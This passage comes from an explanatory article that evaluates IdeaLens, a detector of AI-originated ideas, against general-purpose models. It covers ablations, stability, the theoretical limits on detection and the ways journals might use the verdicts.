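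It makes sense for the average of 68.5% to fall in between, since people and AI both contributed, but it isn't the share of ideas that the AI supplied. IdeaLens estimates the probability that a whole document belongs in the AI group, and most of its scores for clear cases are close to 0% or 100%. The average could come from many reviews with middling scores, or from about two-thirds with very high scores and one-third with very low ones. In the second case, IdeaLens would be giving near-certain scores to individual reviews that have no correct yes-or-no label.

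The boundary between human and mixed ideas is also hard to apply. Rajendhran and colleagues label a text human if an AI only polished it, but mixed if an AI editor added details. An author may not notice that a chatbot has added a caveat while smoothing a paragraph. Shahriar and colleagues write that "a human-conceived idea remains human in essence", even after heavy paraphrasing by an AI. That is reasonable if the paraphrase keeps the idea intact, but it doesn't help once the AI has changed the claim.

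Some research projects divide the work in ways that make the question even harder. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a project that started with more than 135 machine-learning papers and combined them into new research ideas, a process the team called "paper mashing". Four AI reviewers assessed the ideas, and the team asked researchers who had written the original papers whether the ideas were feasible. Four ideas passed this screening, and three of them failed during implementation.

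People had written the original papers, an AI combined them, and both helped choose which ideas to pursue. An editor who wants to know who first proposed an idea would look at the combining step. Rajendhran and colleagues' definition depends on who decided what to say, so it gives more weight to whoever chose among the proposals. The two approaches could label the same paper differently, even with a complete record of how the team worked.

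Such records could still support a better detector than one that outputs only yes or no. Rajendhran and colleagues say that modelling mixed authorship will require data in which researchers control where each idea comes from, and they leave this to future work. For the coral paper, such data might record that the AI proposed the mechanism and the biologist chose the reefs. A finding that the effect holds for only some species would need a separate label, because the biologist reached it by testing and narrowing the AI's suggestion.

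## What the detector responds to, and how stable the signal is

IdeaLens gives a score without a reason, so an editor who sees a flag can't tell what in the paper led to it. Rajendhran and colleagues looked for the cause by removing parts of the outlines to see which ones detection depends on, and by comparing the outline items IdeaLens rates most human with those it rates most AI.

### Content and structure

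Rajendhran and colleagues altered the outlines of 2,500 test documents in four ways and reset the threshold after each change.

| What IdeaLens read | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outline | 0.995 | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Outline without role labels | 0.993 | 93.2% | 2.3% |
| Outline with the items shuffled | 0.993 | 90.5% | 1.9% |
| Role labels alone | 0.601 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
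| Each item alone, with the results averaged | 0.972 | 60.1% | 1.2% |

IdeaLens separates the two groups almost as well without the role labels or the original order. With only the role labels, it does little better than guessing. It therefore relies mainly on the content of the items.

People and AIs evidently arrange documents somewhat differently. A separate, smaller model that the team trained on role labels alone reached an AUROC of 0.913, although it caught only 39% of AI documents at a false positive rate of 1.5%. Structure adds little when a detector also has the content, so the detector would probably not flag a paper just because an AI arranged it.

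Results from test documents that an AI wrote from increasingly detailed prompts support the same conclusion. IdeaLens flagged 86.1% of the documents when the prompt gave a person's main themes, and 78.9% when it also gave the order of the discourse roles. The rate fell to 23.6% when the prompt included the content of the person's outline.

The signal also holds across languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote documents in 24 languages, either from a one-line topic or from the full outline of a page that a person had written. Using English outlines of these documents, IdeaLens flagged 95.3% of those written from a topic and 0.7% of those written from a human page's outline. In Amharic, IdeaLens caught 96% of the documents with AI ideas, while Pangram 4 caught none. The same Gemini model wrote the documents and extracted the outlines, which may have made the human plans easier to recover. Still, vocabulary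 peculiar to AI-written English can't explain these results.

Names affect IdeaLens's score, though they are hardly ideas. The AI that planned the TwiceTold stories favoured certain names, such as "Mara" for characters and "Bellweather" for towns, and the human writers largely kept them. When the team replaced these names with common American ones, IdeaLens's average score for the human-written stories fell from 79.8% to 69.4%, so the names accounted for some of the signal but not most of it.

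### Four contrasts

To identify the content that IdeaLens responds to, the team collected 90,000 outline items, half from those it rated most human and half from those it rated most AI. Both halves had the same mix of discourse roles. GPT-5.6 Sol listed 207 features that might distinguish the halves, and GPT-6 Astra merged these into 79. Gemini 3.8 Flash then rated 13,616 items from 800 other documents on every feature. Of the 79 features, 64 were linked to IdeaLens's scores in the expected direction, 14 showed no clear link, and one was linked in the opposite direction.

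Rajendhran and colleagues sum up the main differences in four contrasts:

| Contrast | Item typical of human ideas | Item typical of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Details that matter, or details that fit anything | A camera's memory-card hatch is inaccessible on a tripod | A speaker has "premium audio fidelity" |
| Usable precision, or only apparent precision | A shop's profit over ten days is more than twice the highest expected cost of some prizes | Developers should use "risk reduction strategies" and "Agile methodologies" |
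| Limited claims, or overextended ones | A new passenger fleet should start service in mid-2022 | A new car will "establish a permanent legacy" |
| Costs kept, or costs left out | A dog owner plans only the first level of training because the nearest facility is 250 miles away | A laptop strikes an "ideal equilibrium" between power, battery life and other qualities |

None of these examples comes from science, but academic writing contributed to 23 of the 79 features. Any peer reviewer would recognize several of the features associated with human writing, such as sources that a reader could find, comparisons with named alternatives and an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. Marin's complaint about references to unnamed studies corresponds closely to the first of these.

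Each feature is weak evidence on its own. The team calculated the chance that an item with a given feature gets a more human score than an item without it, where 50% means no link. Among reasonably common features, the one most strongly linked to human scores was giving people credit only for their own part in something, at 68%, and the one most strongly linked to AI scores was promising every benefit at once, at 27%. A typical academic outline has 16 items, and weak evidence from many items can add up to a confident classification.

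These links don't prove that IdeaLens uses the features. If AI items tend to be vaguer, and IdeaLens detects them by something else, vague items will still get higher AI scores. A better test would be to make a vague item precise, leave everything else alone and score it again.

AI models also named the features and rated the items for them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, largely agreed with Gemini about which way each feature pointed (a correlation of 0.85). The two agreed much less about which items had which feature, averaging 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than an explanation of any single item, and an editor couldn't safely cite one vague sentence as the reason for a flag.

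### Differences between human and AI research ideas

Studies of research ideas have found other differences, mostly in what a scientist chooses to investigate. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, give fuller results from the survey that Evans described. They took the scientific puzzle and its background from each of 121,640 preprints and had 26 models propose hypotheses without access to the original ones. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

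The clearest difference was in *null hypotheses*, which predict that an expected effect is absent. In the coral example, a null hypothesis might be that tides make no difference to survival when temperature is equal. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did.

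The study also reports a classifier that separates null statements from other statements with 99.5% accuracy. It doesn't detect whether a person or an AI came up with a statement. Null hypotheses would be almost useless for finding AI papers anyway, because only 0.8% of human papers propose one. Even if AIs never proposed any, a detector that flagged every paper without one would wrongly flag the other 99.2% of human papers.

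The absence of null hypotheses resembles two of the contrasts in IdeaLens's scores, overextended claims and missing costs. In each case, the AI leaves out the possibility that something doesn't work. The absence also seems to come more from content than from wording. When Bao, Wu and colleagues had an AI polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, the proportion of null statements stayed the same.

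Other differences depend on the model. Models without a reasoning step produced hypotheses that closely resembled one another, but hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors'. A detector that relied on AI ideas being alike could therefore work on one type of model and fail on the other. AI and human ideas can still differ when they are equally varied. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), which concerns ideas in general, found gaps in AI output that persisted across 66 models and remained when a person worked with the AI.

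AI research ideas also tend to keep an existing question and change the method. According to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), only 10.5% of AI ideas contained a research question that was absent from the papers the AI started from. The rate was higher in sociology and business, while AI ideas in the natural sciences almost always kept an existing question. An AI might therefore be more likely to suggest a new way to measure water flow over coral than a new question about coral. But many scientists also work on existing questions, so keeping one is weak evidence that the idea in any one paper came from an AI. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise compares distributions of ideas instead of judging individual ideas.

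In an earlier study of the quality of AI ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si et al., 2024), experts rated AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and human ideas 4.84. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and the AI ideas fared worse in practice, but it shows that AI ideas don't always look dull or derivative to experts.

### Vagueness or origin

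Careful work, whether by a human or an AI, has traceable sources, stated limits and admitted drawbacks. IdeaLens might therefore be measuring vagueness as a proxy for AI origin. If so, it would flag a biologist who writes in generalities and miss an AI that writes precisely.

Decent evidence suggests that vagueness alone seldom gets a person's writing flagged. IdeaLens flagged only one of the 10,000 web pages from 2019, many of which must have been vague. It also flagged 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English, or 2.2% when each format had its own threshold. But nobody measured how vague these pages and essays were, and a school essay full of simple opinions may be vague in a different way from an AI's research plan.

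Rajendhran and colleagues also checked whether IdeaLens was just reacting to the amount of detail in a prompt. They repeated the test with increasingly detailed prompts, but took the outlines from AI documents instead of human ones. IdeaLens flagged between 96.6% and 99.2% of the resulting documents at every level of detail, so a longer and more detailed prompt doesn't by itself make a document look human.

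This control shows that the content of the plan matters, but it doesn't answer the objection because IdeaLens could be responding to either the plan's origin or its vagueness. IdeaLens had already flagged 98.1% of the AI documents that supplied the outlines. If it flagged them because they were vague, their outlines would make the new documents vague too, however many items the prompt included.

The 16 TwiceTold stories that IdeaLens missed give the objection some support. Their writers generally followed the AI's outline but added events or details about the imagined world, and 12 of the stories had elements of fantasy or speculation. Across all 50 stories, the writers kept 94.1% of the AI's outline, and about a fifth of the content in their versions was new. A modest amount of human detail may therefore be enough to keep IdeaLens from detecting an AI's plot, and a scientist who tests an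 AI's hypothesis adds much more than that.

A direct test of this objection would compare human and AI documents that are equally precise. The objection would fail if IdeaLens could still tell them apart, whether they were vague or precise, but the preprint does not report such a test.

The risk that IdeaLens misses ideas from a precise AI has had even less attention. AI systems found new research results in 2026, including mathematical proofs, but none of the test collections includes such results. In a correct proof, the conditions are exact, the claims don't go beyond what is proved, and the reader can check each step, so it would look human by the four contrasts. IdeaLens might flag it for some other reason, but nobody has published evidence either way.

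*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a general version of this problem. Anyone who builds a detector needs a rule for labelling documents according to how they were produced. The detector can predict those labels very accurately even if the rule has little to do with what its users want to know. In the documents that Pangram labelled for IdeaLens, vagueness and AI origin probably went together, so training did little to make IdeaLens distinguish them.

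### Newer models and disguised text

Any difference between human and AI ideas may also change as the models do. To check this, Rajendhran and colleagues gave 250 story prompts to four models released after June 2026, when the detector's training documents end. The table compares the detection rates for these models' stories with those for stories by five older models from the same benchmark.

| Model that wrote the stories | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
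|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | 97.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.2% | 17.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.0% | 41.2% | 99.2% |

IdeaLens missed about half of the stories by the two Claude models. ProseLens missed even more, so the decline isn't limited to detectors that use ideas. Both detectors were trained on the same documents, none of which were by these newer AIs. A lower threshold set for creative writing raised IdeaLens's detection rates to between 66% and 91%.

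The age of the training data may not be the whole explanation. IdeaLens detected 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's own versions of the 50 TwiceTold stories, and 94.9% of the documents in various formats that GPT-5.6 models wrote from a bare topic. The type of story or the prompt may therefore matter as much as the release date. No similar test exists for scientific writing, so IdeaLens could do better or worse on papers planned by these models.

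Tools that disguise AI text reduce detection mainly when they alter the content. Inserting invisible characters had almost no effect on IdeaLens, because the characters disappear when Gemini writes the outline. The humanizer StealthGPT cut IdeaLens's detection rate from 90.3% to 57.9%, and its rewriting kept only 43% of the original outline items. With one type of paraphrasing software, the documents that IdeaLens still detected had kept an average of 84% of their outline items, while those it no longer detected had kept 34%. This makes it more likely that the humanizer in the test on abstracts also changed the abstracts' claims.

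### Checking the same document again

The same document can get different scores because Gemini writes a slightly different outline each time, with more items in some runs than in others. The team extracted outlines five times for each of 400 documents from three outside collections, one of them Saha and colleagues' peer reviews. They picked half of the documents at random and half because their scores were within five percentage points of the threshold.

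All five runs gave the same verdict for 94% of the random documents, but for only 52.5% of those near the threshold. No run flagged any of the human-written random documents. Most of the documents near the threshold were AI-written, so the instability mainly affected whether IdeaLens flagged AI text.

Rajendhran and colleagues also break the changes down by distance from the threshold, measured in log-odds. Converted roughly into scores, their results are:

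| Average score over five runs | Documents | Share with at least one different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 98% | 133 | 3.0% |
| 91% to 98% | 94 | 57.4% |
| 79% to 91% | 29 | 100% |
| 46% to 79% | 23 | 78.3% |
| Below 46% | 121 | 1.7% |

Even at scores around 95%, more than half of the documents changed verdict at least once. The share is probably lower for ordinary documents with such scores, because half of this sample came from near the threshold. Druckenmiller's op-ed scored 98.3%, just inside the stable range at the top.

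The test held each document's format fixed, but in normal use Gemini chooses the format too, so verdicts may vary somewhat more than they did in the test. In a separate check on the same 400 documents, Gemini chose the same format in all five runs for 93.2% of them. Averaging several extractions would probably make the verdicts more stable, but the team didn't test this. Five extractions would cost about 30 cents per document.

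### The limit on any detector

Better training and repeated extraction can reduce errors, but there is a limit that no detector can pass. Let $P_A(x)$ be the probability that an AI source produces document $x$, and $P_H(x)$ the probability that a human source does. A detector flags some set of documents, $F$. Its detection rate $d$ is the total of $P_A(x)$ over that set, and its false positive rate $f$ is the total of $P_H(x)$, so

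$$d - f = \sum_{x \in F} \left[P_A(x) - P_H(x)\right]$$

This is largest if $F$ contains every document that the AI source is more likely to produce and no document that the human source is more likely to produce. The largest possible value is called the *total variation distance* between the two sources:

$$d - f \le TV(P_A, P_H) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_A(x) - P_H(x)\right|$$

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts the difference twice, once for documents the AI is more likely to produce and once for documents humans are more likely to produce. The distance runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same document.

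Suppose that every plan for a coral paper is vague, average or precise. An AI's plans are 50% vague, 30% average and 20% precise, while biologists' plans are 10% vague, 30% average and 60% precise. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4. A detector that flags only vague plans has a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Flagging average plans as well raises the rates to 80% and 40%, so the difference is still 40 points. No other rule based on these three categories gives a larger difference.

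If a new AI produces 20% vague, 30% average and 50% precise plans, the distance falls to 0.1. The best detector can then gain only 10 points, even if its makers know all these percentages exactly.

Schnell writes the same limit in terms of errors. If half of all documents come from each source, the lowest possible average error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - TV(P_A, P_H)\right]$$

For the first set of coral plans, that is 30%.

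Two groups of ideas may be hard to tell apart even when their average ratings differ. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the AI ideas scored 0.80 points higher for novelty on average, but the standard deviation within each group was about 1.8. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, the total variation distance between them would be about 0.18, so a detector that used only these ratings could have a detection rate at most 18 percentage points above its false positive rate.

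*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used this limit to argue that detection must become harder as AI text grows more like human text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that more text can restore the separation. If a detector is given many independent samples from the same source, even a small difference between sources adds up, and the distance approaches 1.

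The second argument helps explain how IdeaLens can classify a document confidently even though each item is weak evidence. But the items in one outline aren't independent. Once an author has chosen a hypothesis about tides, for example, many of the other items follow from it, so 16 items provide less evidence than 16 separate samples would. Longer documents help somewhat. When the team gave IdeaLens random 500-word excerpts instead of full documents, its detection rate fell from 96.5% to 91.4%.

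Test results can show that two sources are far apart, but not that they are close. IdeaLens caught 51.2% of Claude Fable 5.1's stories and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the human stories in the same benchmark, so the distance between the two groups must be at least 0.51. It could be much larger, because IdeaLens may be missing differences that a retrained version would find. Its poor result therefore doesn't mean that Claude's ideas have become human-like.

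An outline can't separate the sources better than the full document does because, as Schnell points out, a cruder measure can lose separation but can't create it. Consistent with this, ProseLens beats IdeaLens on documents whose ideas and words have the same source. An outline is useful when a document's words would mislead the detector.

The formula also treats human writing as one fixed source. Schnell instead describes two changing families of sources, because people write differently across fields and languages, and AI output varies with the model and prompt. The distance between human and AI text may be large in pooled collections but small within a particular field. Developers can sample AI text whenever they like, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes, but they have no equivalent way to sample writing from every group of scientists.

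Certainty that an AI produced the idea in a single paper would require that no person could have produced it, and few scientific ideas meet that standard. If biologists and an AI would propose the tidal hypothesis equally often given the same evidence, the hypothesis is not evidence of its source, and any verdict has to be based on the rest of the paper.

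## General-purpose models take the same tests, December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Desai and colleagues reported in a preprint that several general-purpose AI models find more differences between human and AI ideas than IdeaLens does, with only a written prompt and no special training. Seven of the eight people who made IdeaLens are among the preprint's twelve authors, so these seven had no obvious reason to make their own detector look weak. Another author is Bradley Emi of Pangram, which provided credits for the project.

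### One prompt, two questions

Each model read one document at a time, with no web access, reference texts or labelled examples. The prompt had separate questions about who originated the ideas and who wrote the prose. Before answering, the model had to list its observations, quote a passage for each, rate how strongly each one pointed to a person or an AI, and name the deciding factor. It then estimated the AI's share of the ideas and of the prose, each from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues counted the ideas or prose as AI if the estimated share was at least 0.5.

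IdeaLens normally reads an outline, but these models read the full text. Only the prompt discouraged them from judging the ideas by the wording.

The documents came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing, many of which had already been used to test IdeaLens. The study tested ten models on all 36,427 documents. It used a sample of 860 to save money when testing the full group of 72 models, which were released between July 2024 and November 2026.

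| Ideas | Words | Documents in the full set | Documents in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 11,689 | 229 |
| Person | AI | 8,539 | 294 |
| AI | AI | 16,149 | 287 |
| AI | Person | 50 | 50 |

The main accuracy figure is the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies. The last group contains only the 50 TwiceTold stories, which people wrote from an AI's outlines. They make up about 0.1% of the full set but count for a quarter of the average, so misjudging one story lowers a model's result by half a percentage point.

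### Results on ideas

On the full set, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 90.2% on ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 88.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon 88.6%, against 87.1% for IdeaLens. These differences are small partly because Opus 5.5 and Carbon recognised fewer of the TwiceTold stories than IdeaLens did. Averaged over the other three groups, the general models scored 96% to 98% and IdeaLens 93%.

Most of that lead comes from documents that an AI both planned and wrote. The three general models caught 92% to 95% of these, while IdeaLens caught 85%. The full set includes 980 stories by the four newer models whose stories IdeaLens had already had trouble detecting. If IdeaLens missed these stories at the same rate as before, they account for about a sixth of its misses in this group.

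Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average on the sample but was too expensive to run on the full set. The table gives the share of documents in each group for which a detector correctly identified the source of the ideas.

| Detector | Person's ideas and words | Person's ideas, AI's words | AI's ideas and words | AI's ideas, person's words | Average | Average without the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
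| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 99.3% | 89.2% | 98% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 95.9% | 90.2% | 80% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 96.6% | 91.3% | 72% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 98.0% | 93.7% | 62% | 88.3% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 88.5% | 64% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| IdeaLens | 100% | 93.4% | 83.8% | 68% | 86.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6% | 98.0% | 90.6% | 30% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

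Fable 5.2 leads IdeaLens by about 10 points when the 50 short stories are included and by about 4 when they are not. Gemini 4 Argon finishes 17 points behind Fable 5.2 and below IdeaLens with the stories, but is level with Fable 5.2 without them. The ranking of the general models therefore depends mostly on the stories. If every document in the sample counts equally, Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2, at 96.5% against 96.0%.

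### The 50 stories

Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas of 49 of the 50 stories to an AI, but a detector could do that by flagging almost everything. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, also scored 98% on the stories' ideas, but it attributed the prose of nearly all of them to an AI too. On the full set, it wrongly flagged the ideas in about half of the documents where an AI had put a person's ideas into words. Fable 5.2 seems to have judged ideas separately from prose, since it called the prose of all 50 stories human and almost never flagged a person's ideas in AI wording.

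For one story, about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 estimated the AI's share of the ideas at 90%, mainly because of the story's stock choices and a moral introduced with "From that day on". It estimated the AI's share of the prose at 10%, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size", which an AI would be unlikely to make.

All 50 plots came from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose habits may make its plots easier to recognise than those of other models. Models recognising their own company's work can't explain the result, because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 recognised more of the plots than OpenAI's newer models did.

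The results are harder to apply to science. About 30% of the full set comes from collections of peer reviews, abstracts and other academic writing, but Desai and colleagues don't separately report how accurately the models judged ideas in these documents. They also left out 694 documents that didn't clearly belong to one of the four groups. The prompt asks for the AI's share of the ideas, but the study doesn't test whether an answer of 0.4 for joint work means that the AI supplied about 40% of them.

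### False positives

Of 9,687 English documents written by people with no AI involvement, IdeaLens wrongly flagged the ideas in 0.21%, or about 20. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about seven, GPT-6.1 Sol about five and Gemini 4 Carbon none.

An editor who allows AI polishing will care more about false flags on documents that express human ideas in AI wording. On the full set, IdeaLens wrongly flagged 4.5% of these documents, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3% for Opus 5.5 and 2.0% for Carbon. On the sample, Fable 5.2 wrongly flagged about 2 of 294, or 0.7%.

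This would make a large difference to the journal with 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 have an AI's ideas in a person's words and 900 have people's ideas that an AI has reworded. With IdeaLens, about 59% of the flags would be right. At Fable 5.2's rates, the journal would flag 98 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 6 of the 900, so 94% of the flags would be right. However, two errors in 294 are also compatible with a true error rate of 2.4%, in which case about 22 flags would be wrong and 82% would be right. Nobody has measured either rate on manuscripts.

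The models may produce more false positives on new documents than on old ones. Desai and colleagues had five models judge the prose, but not the ideas, of 812 news articles and op-eds from November 2026 that Pangram 4.1 had labelled human. Four of the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the documents as AI-written, and the fifth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, flagged 20.6%. Some of those flags may be correct, since Pangram could have missed text from the newest models.

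### How much depends on the prompt

The wording of the prompt matters more for judging ideas than for judging prose. Desai and colleagues tried four versions on GPT-6.1 Sol with about 5,500 documents:

| Prompt | AI ideas caught | Human ideas wrongly flagged | Human ideas in AI wording wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare question | 98.9% | 22.9% | 35.8% |
| With definitions | 97.9% | 11.3% | 15.8% |
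| With structured reasoning | 96.8% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| With ideas and prose judged together | 95.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The first prompt is similar to what an editor might type when asking a chatbot whether an AI came up with the ideas in a manuscript. With that prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than a third of the human ideas that an AI had worded. The model apparently does not separate ideas from wording unless the prompt explains the difference and makes it work through the evidence. Overall accuracy on prose rose only slightly, from 88.3% with the first prompt to 89.8% with the last.

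Tuning may also explain some of the final prompt's success. The 5,500 documents came from 13 datasets, which were probably among the 24 in the main test. If so, the team chose the prompt partly on the test data, which would make the general models look slightly better against IdeaLens, which still uses the threshold that Rajendhran and colleagues set on separate documents.

### Rapid improvement, and the cost

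General-purpose models have only recently become good at this. GPT-4o, from August 2024, got both the ideas and the prose right 27% of the time, averaged over the four groups. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in December 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 91% in November 2026. On ideas alone, the three models scored 54%, 80% and 97%.

A smaller test shows a similar rise for prose. *AI Has an Eye for AI*, by n8programs, used 100 examples to test models with no training for the task. GPT-4.1 got 71% right in 2025, and by early 2026 both the GPT and Claude series had passed 90%.

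Desai and colleagues had general capability scores for 61 models, and these scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the ability to get both answers right. Detection therefore seems to improve as a side effect of making models more capable. They also suggest that newer models benefit from training on a web that contains much more AI text. Either way, companies improve detection when they release better models, whereas someone has to retrain IdeaLens to keep it current.

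Open-weight models are still well behind. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 79% on ideas. Nemotron 3.5, from the same NVIDIA family as the model IdeaLens is built on, scored 58% on the full set. Special training still makes a large difference for a weaker model.

For 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27 at standard prices, IdeaLens roughly $60, Fable 5.2 about $195, and Pangram 4.1 $376. Using GPT-6.1 Sol or Fable 5.2 doesn't require building a training set. Desai and colleagues estimate that their experiments on human and AI authorship cost about $10,600, excluding some runs, while the outlines for IdeaLens cost $66,400.

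### Had the models seen the answers?

Many of the test documents were public before the newest models finished training. A model could have learned that an essay came from a well-known collection of human writing, and so classified it correctly without judging its ideas.

This is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's result on the TwiceTold stories, because they came out in October 2026 and the model's knowledge ends in June. But some risk remains, since a stated cutoff usually covers only the first and largest stage of training, as Desai and colleagues point out.

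They also tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that were newer than both models' cutoffs. Opus 5.5 averaged 89.7% on ideas, compared with 89.2% on the older fiction, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 90.5% to 87.1%. The TwiceTold stories supply a quarter of the average on both sides of this comparison, so the old and new results are not fully independent. But the new set also contained 50 human stories published that October and 100 that the two models had just written, and prior exposure can't have helped with those. The models also didn't seem to judge their own stories differently, since both rated GPT-6.1 Sol's stories as more AI-like than Opus 5.5's.

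Models could also use dates as a shortcut, since a text from 2015 can't have come from a chatbot. The team replaced every year with 2026 in 190 documents and ran the models again. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Carbon each changed at most two of their 190 verdicts on ideas, about as many as when they read the unchanged documents twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30, nearly all from human to AI, so it had been relying on dates. A model could still infer a document's age from the events it mentions. A document's age can't help editors, because every manuscript they receive is new.

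### Whether the explanations are the real reasons

IdeaLens gives only a score, so an editor might prefer a model that lists its evidence. These explanations are somewhat consistent across models. Desai and colleagues compared explanations from Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon, two models at a time, on about 2,850 documents. Opus 5.5 matched the points in each pair of explanations, and two people checked a small sample of its matches.

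| Agreement between two models | Ideas | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 97–98% | 96–97% |
| Overlap in the points they list (1 is complete) | 0.85–0.92 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Shared points that both interpret in the same way | 63–76% | 84–88% |
| Overlap in the deciding points (1 is complete) | 0.54–0.64 | 0.63–0.68 |

When the models judge ideas, they mostly list the same features but often disagree about what those features indicate. When they judge prose, their lists overlap less, but they interpret the shared features more consistently. The models seem to agree fairly well on what AI wording looks like, but less on what makes an idea an AI's.

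The points often resemble the features that Rajendhran and colleagues found, such as precise technical detail in human ideas and untailored recommendations in AI ones. The models are very unlikely to have copied these from the IdeaLens preprint, which is too recent, but they may have learned similar opinions from the many people who write online about the signs of AI text.

Even complete agreement wouldn't show that a stated reason produced the verdict. In 9.5% of Opus 5.5's explanations of fully human texts, a date was cited as evidence that the text predated AI writing. But changing the dates had almost no effect on the model's verdicts, so the cited dates probably decided few of them. The comparison of prompts shows that working through the observations helps, but writing out an argument can help a model even if parts of the argument are false.

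Some of the reasons are also impossible to check. Opus 5.5 judged a poem about a lonely butterfly to be a person's idea partly because its writer seemed to be "working from feeling rather than design". The verdict was correct, but a poet who received the opposite one would have no way to answer it. A claim that a paper cites unnamed studies is more useful, because an editor can check it by reading the paper. This would confirm a weakness in the paper, but the editor would need other evidence to show that an AI had caused it.

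### What remains for a specialised detector

An editor who wants the most accurate verdict today may no longer need a specialised idea detector. IdeaLens still has the advantage of removing nearly all of the original wording through its outlines, while an editor has to trust a general model to disregard that wording. A journal can also keep its own copy of IdeaLens, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model such as Fable 5.2 at any time. But IdeaLens normally needs Gemini to produce its outlines, so it doesn't keep manuscripts confidential or end a journal's dependence on outside companies.

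The general models' success makes it more likely that finished texts contain real signs of where their ideas came from. IdeaLens learned from Pangram's labels, including their errors, and the general models had no such training, yet both usually classify the same documents correctly. Those signs may still be only vagueness, since the features the general models cite are much like those linked to IdeaLens's scores.

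More immediately, anyone with a chatbot can now form a suspicion about a text. In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether an AI had written a story it had published. The story's author had been accused of using AI but was later cleared. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early. The same models can often name the human author of an anonymous text, and Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 unpublished ICML reviews from 2020. But the argument about *Granta* depends on a strong model and a careful prompt. A reader who asks a cheap model without a careful prompt can get an equally confident explanation that is much more likely to be wrong.

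## Reactions, and what a verdict can be used for

*Nature* reported on IdeaLens in October 2026, and Pangram's Max Spero discussed it with *Science*. According to 网易, Spero called the method innovative and an advance for the field. He isn't neutral, since Pangram supplied the labels used to train IdeaLens and gave the project research credits. But the model he praised also exposes a weakness in his own product, Pangram 4, which flags more than 90% of documents that an AI writes from a person's complete outline.

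Spero praises the method, but that doesn't settle whether an editor should act on a verdict. People who wrote about AI in research in the second half of 2026 disagree about how much the source of an idea should count.

### Checking ideas while allowing AI wording

An idea detector could, in principle, let a journal allow AI-generated wording and still check for AI-generated ideas. The journal would run every submission through the detector, and an editor would use the flags only to decide which papers to examine more closely, not to accuse anyone.

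The editor would also know to look for vague claims about research gaps. Marin thinks that models make these claims because published papers always announce their own novelty, and models learn to do the same. If a flagged paper says that nobody has studied tides and coral "in sufficient depth", the editor can ask which studies fell short and why. An author who knows the field could answer in a few lines.

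IdeaLens works best against careless authors, because anyone can run a draft through the public demo before submitting it and keep adding specific details until the score drops. The main publishers' rules allow AI-generated ideas if the author discloses them, so a correct flag could reveal at most a missing disclosure.

A journal could also use the verdicts only for counting. Suppose it flags a share $q$ of its submissions and knows the detection rate $d$ and the false positive rate $f$. The share of submissions with AI ideas is then

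$$p = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

If the journal flags 11.6% of its submissions, and IdeaLens's true and false positive rates are 68% and 5.3%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 manuscripts, then an estimated 10% of submissions have AI ideas. No author has to defend a flagged paper, and the formula subtracts the expected number of wrong flags. A journal could repeat the count every year to see whether AI is supplying more of its field's ideas. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the two rates, which nobody has measured on manuscripts. If the honest authors had written without AI, so that the false positive rate was 0.6%, the same 11.6% would mean that about 16% of papers had AI ideas.

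### Why a score can't stand alone

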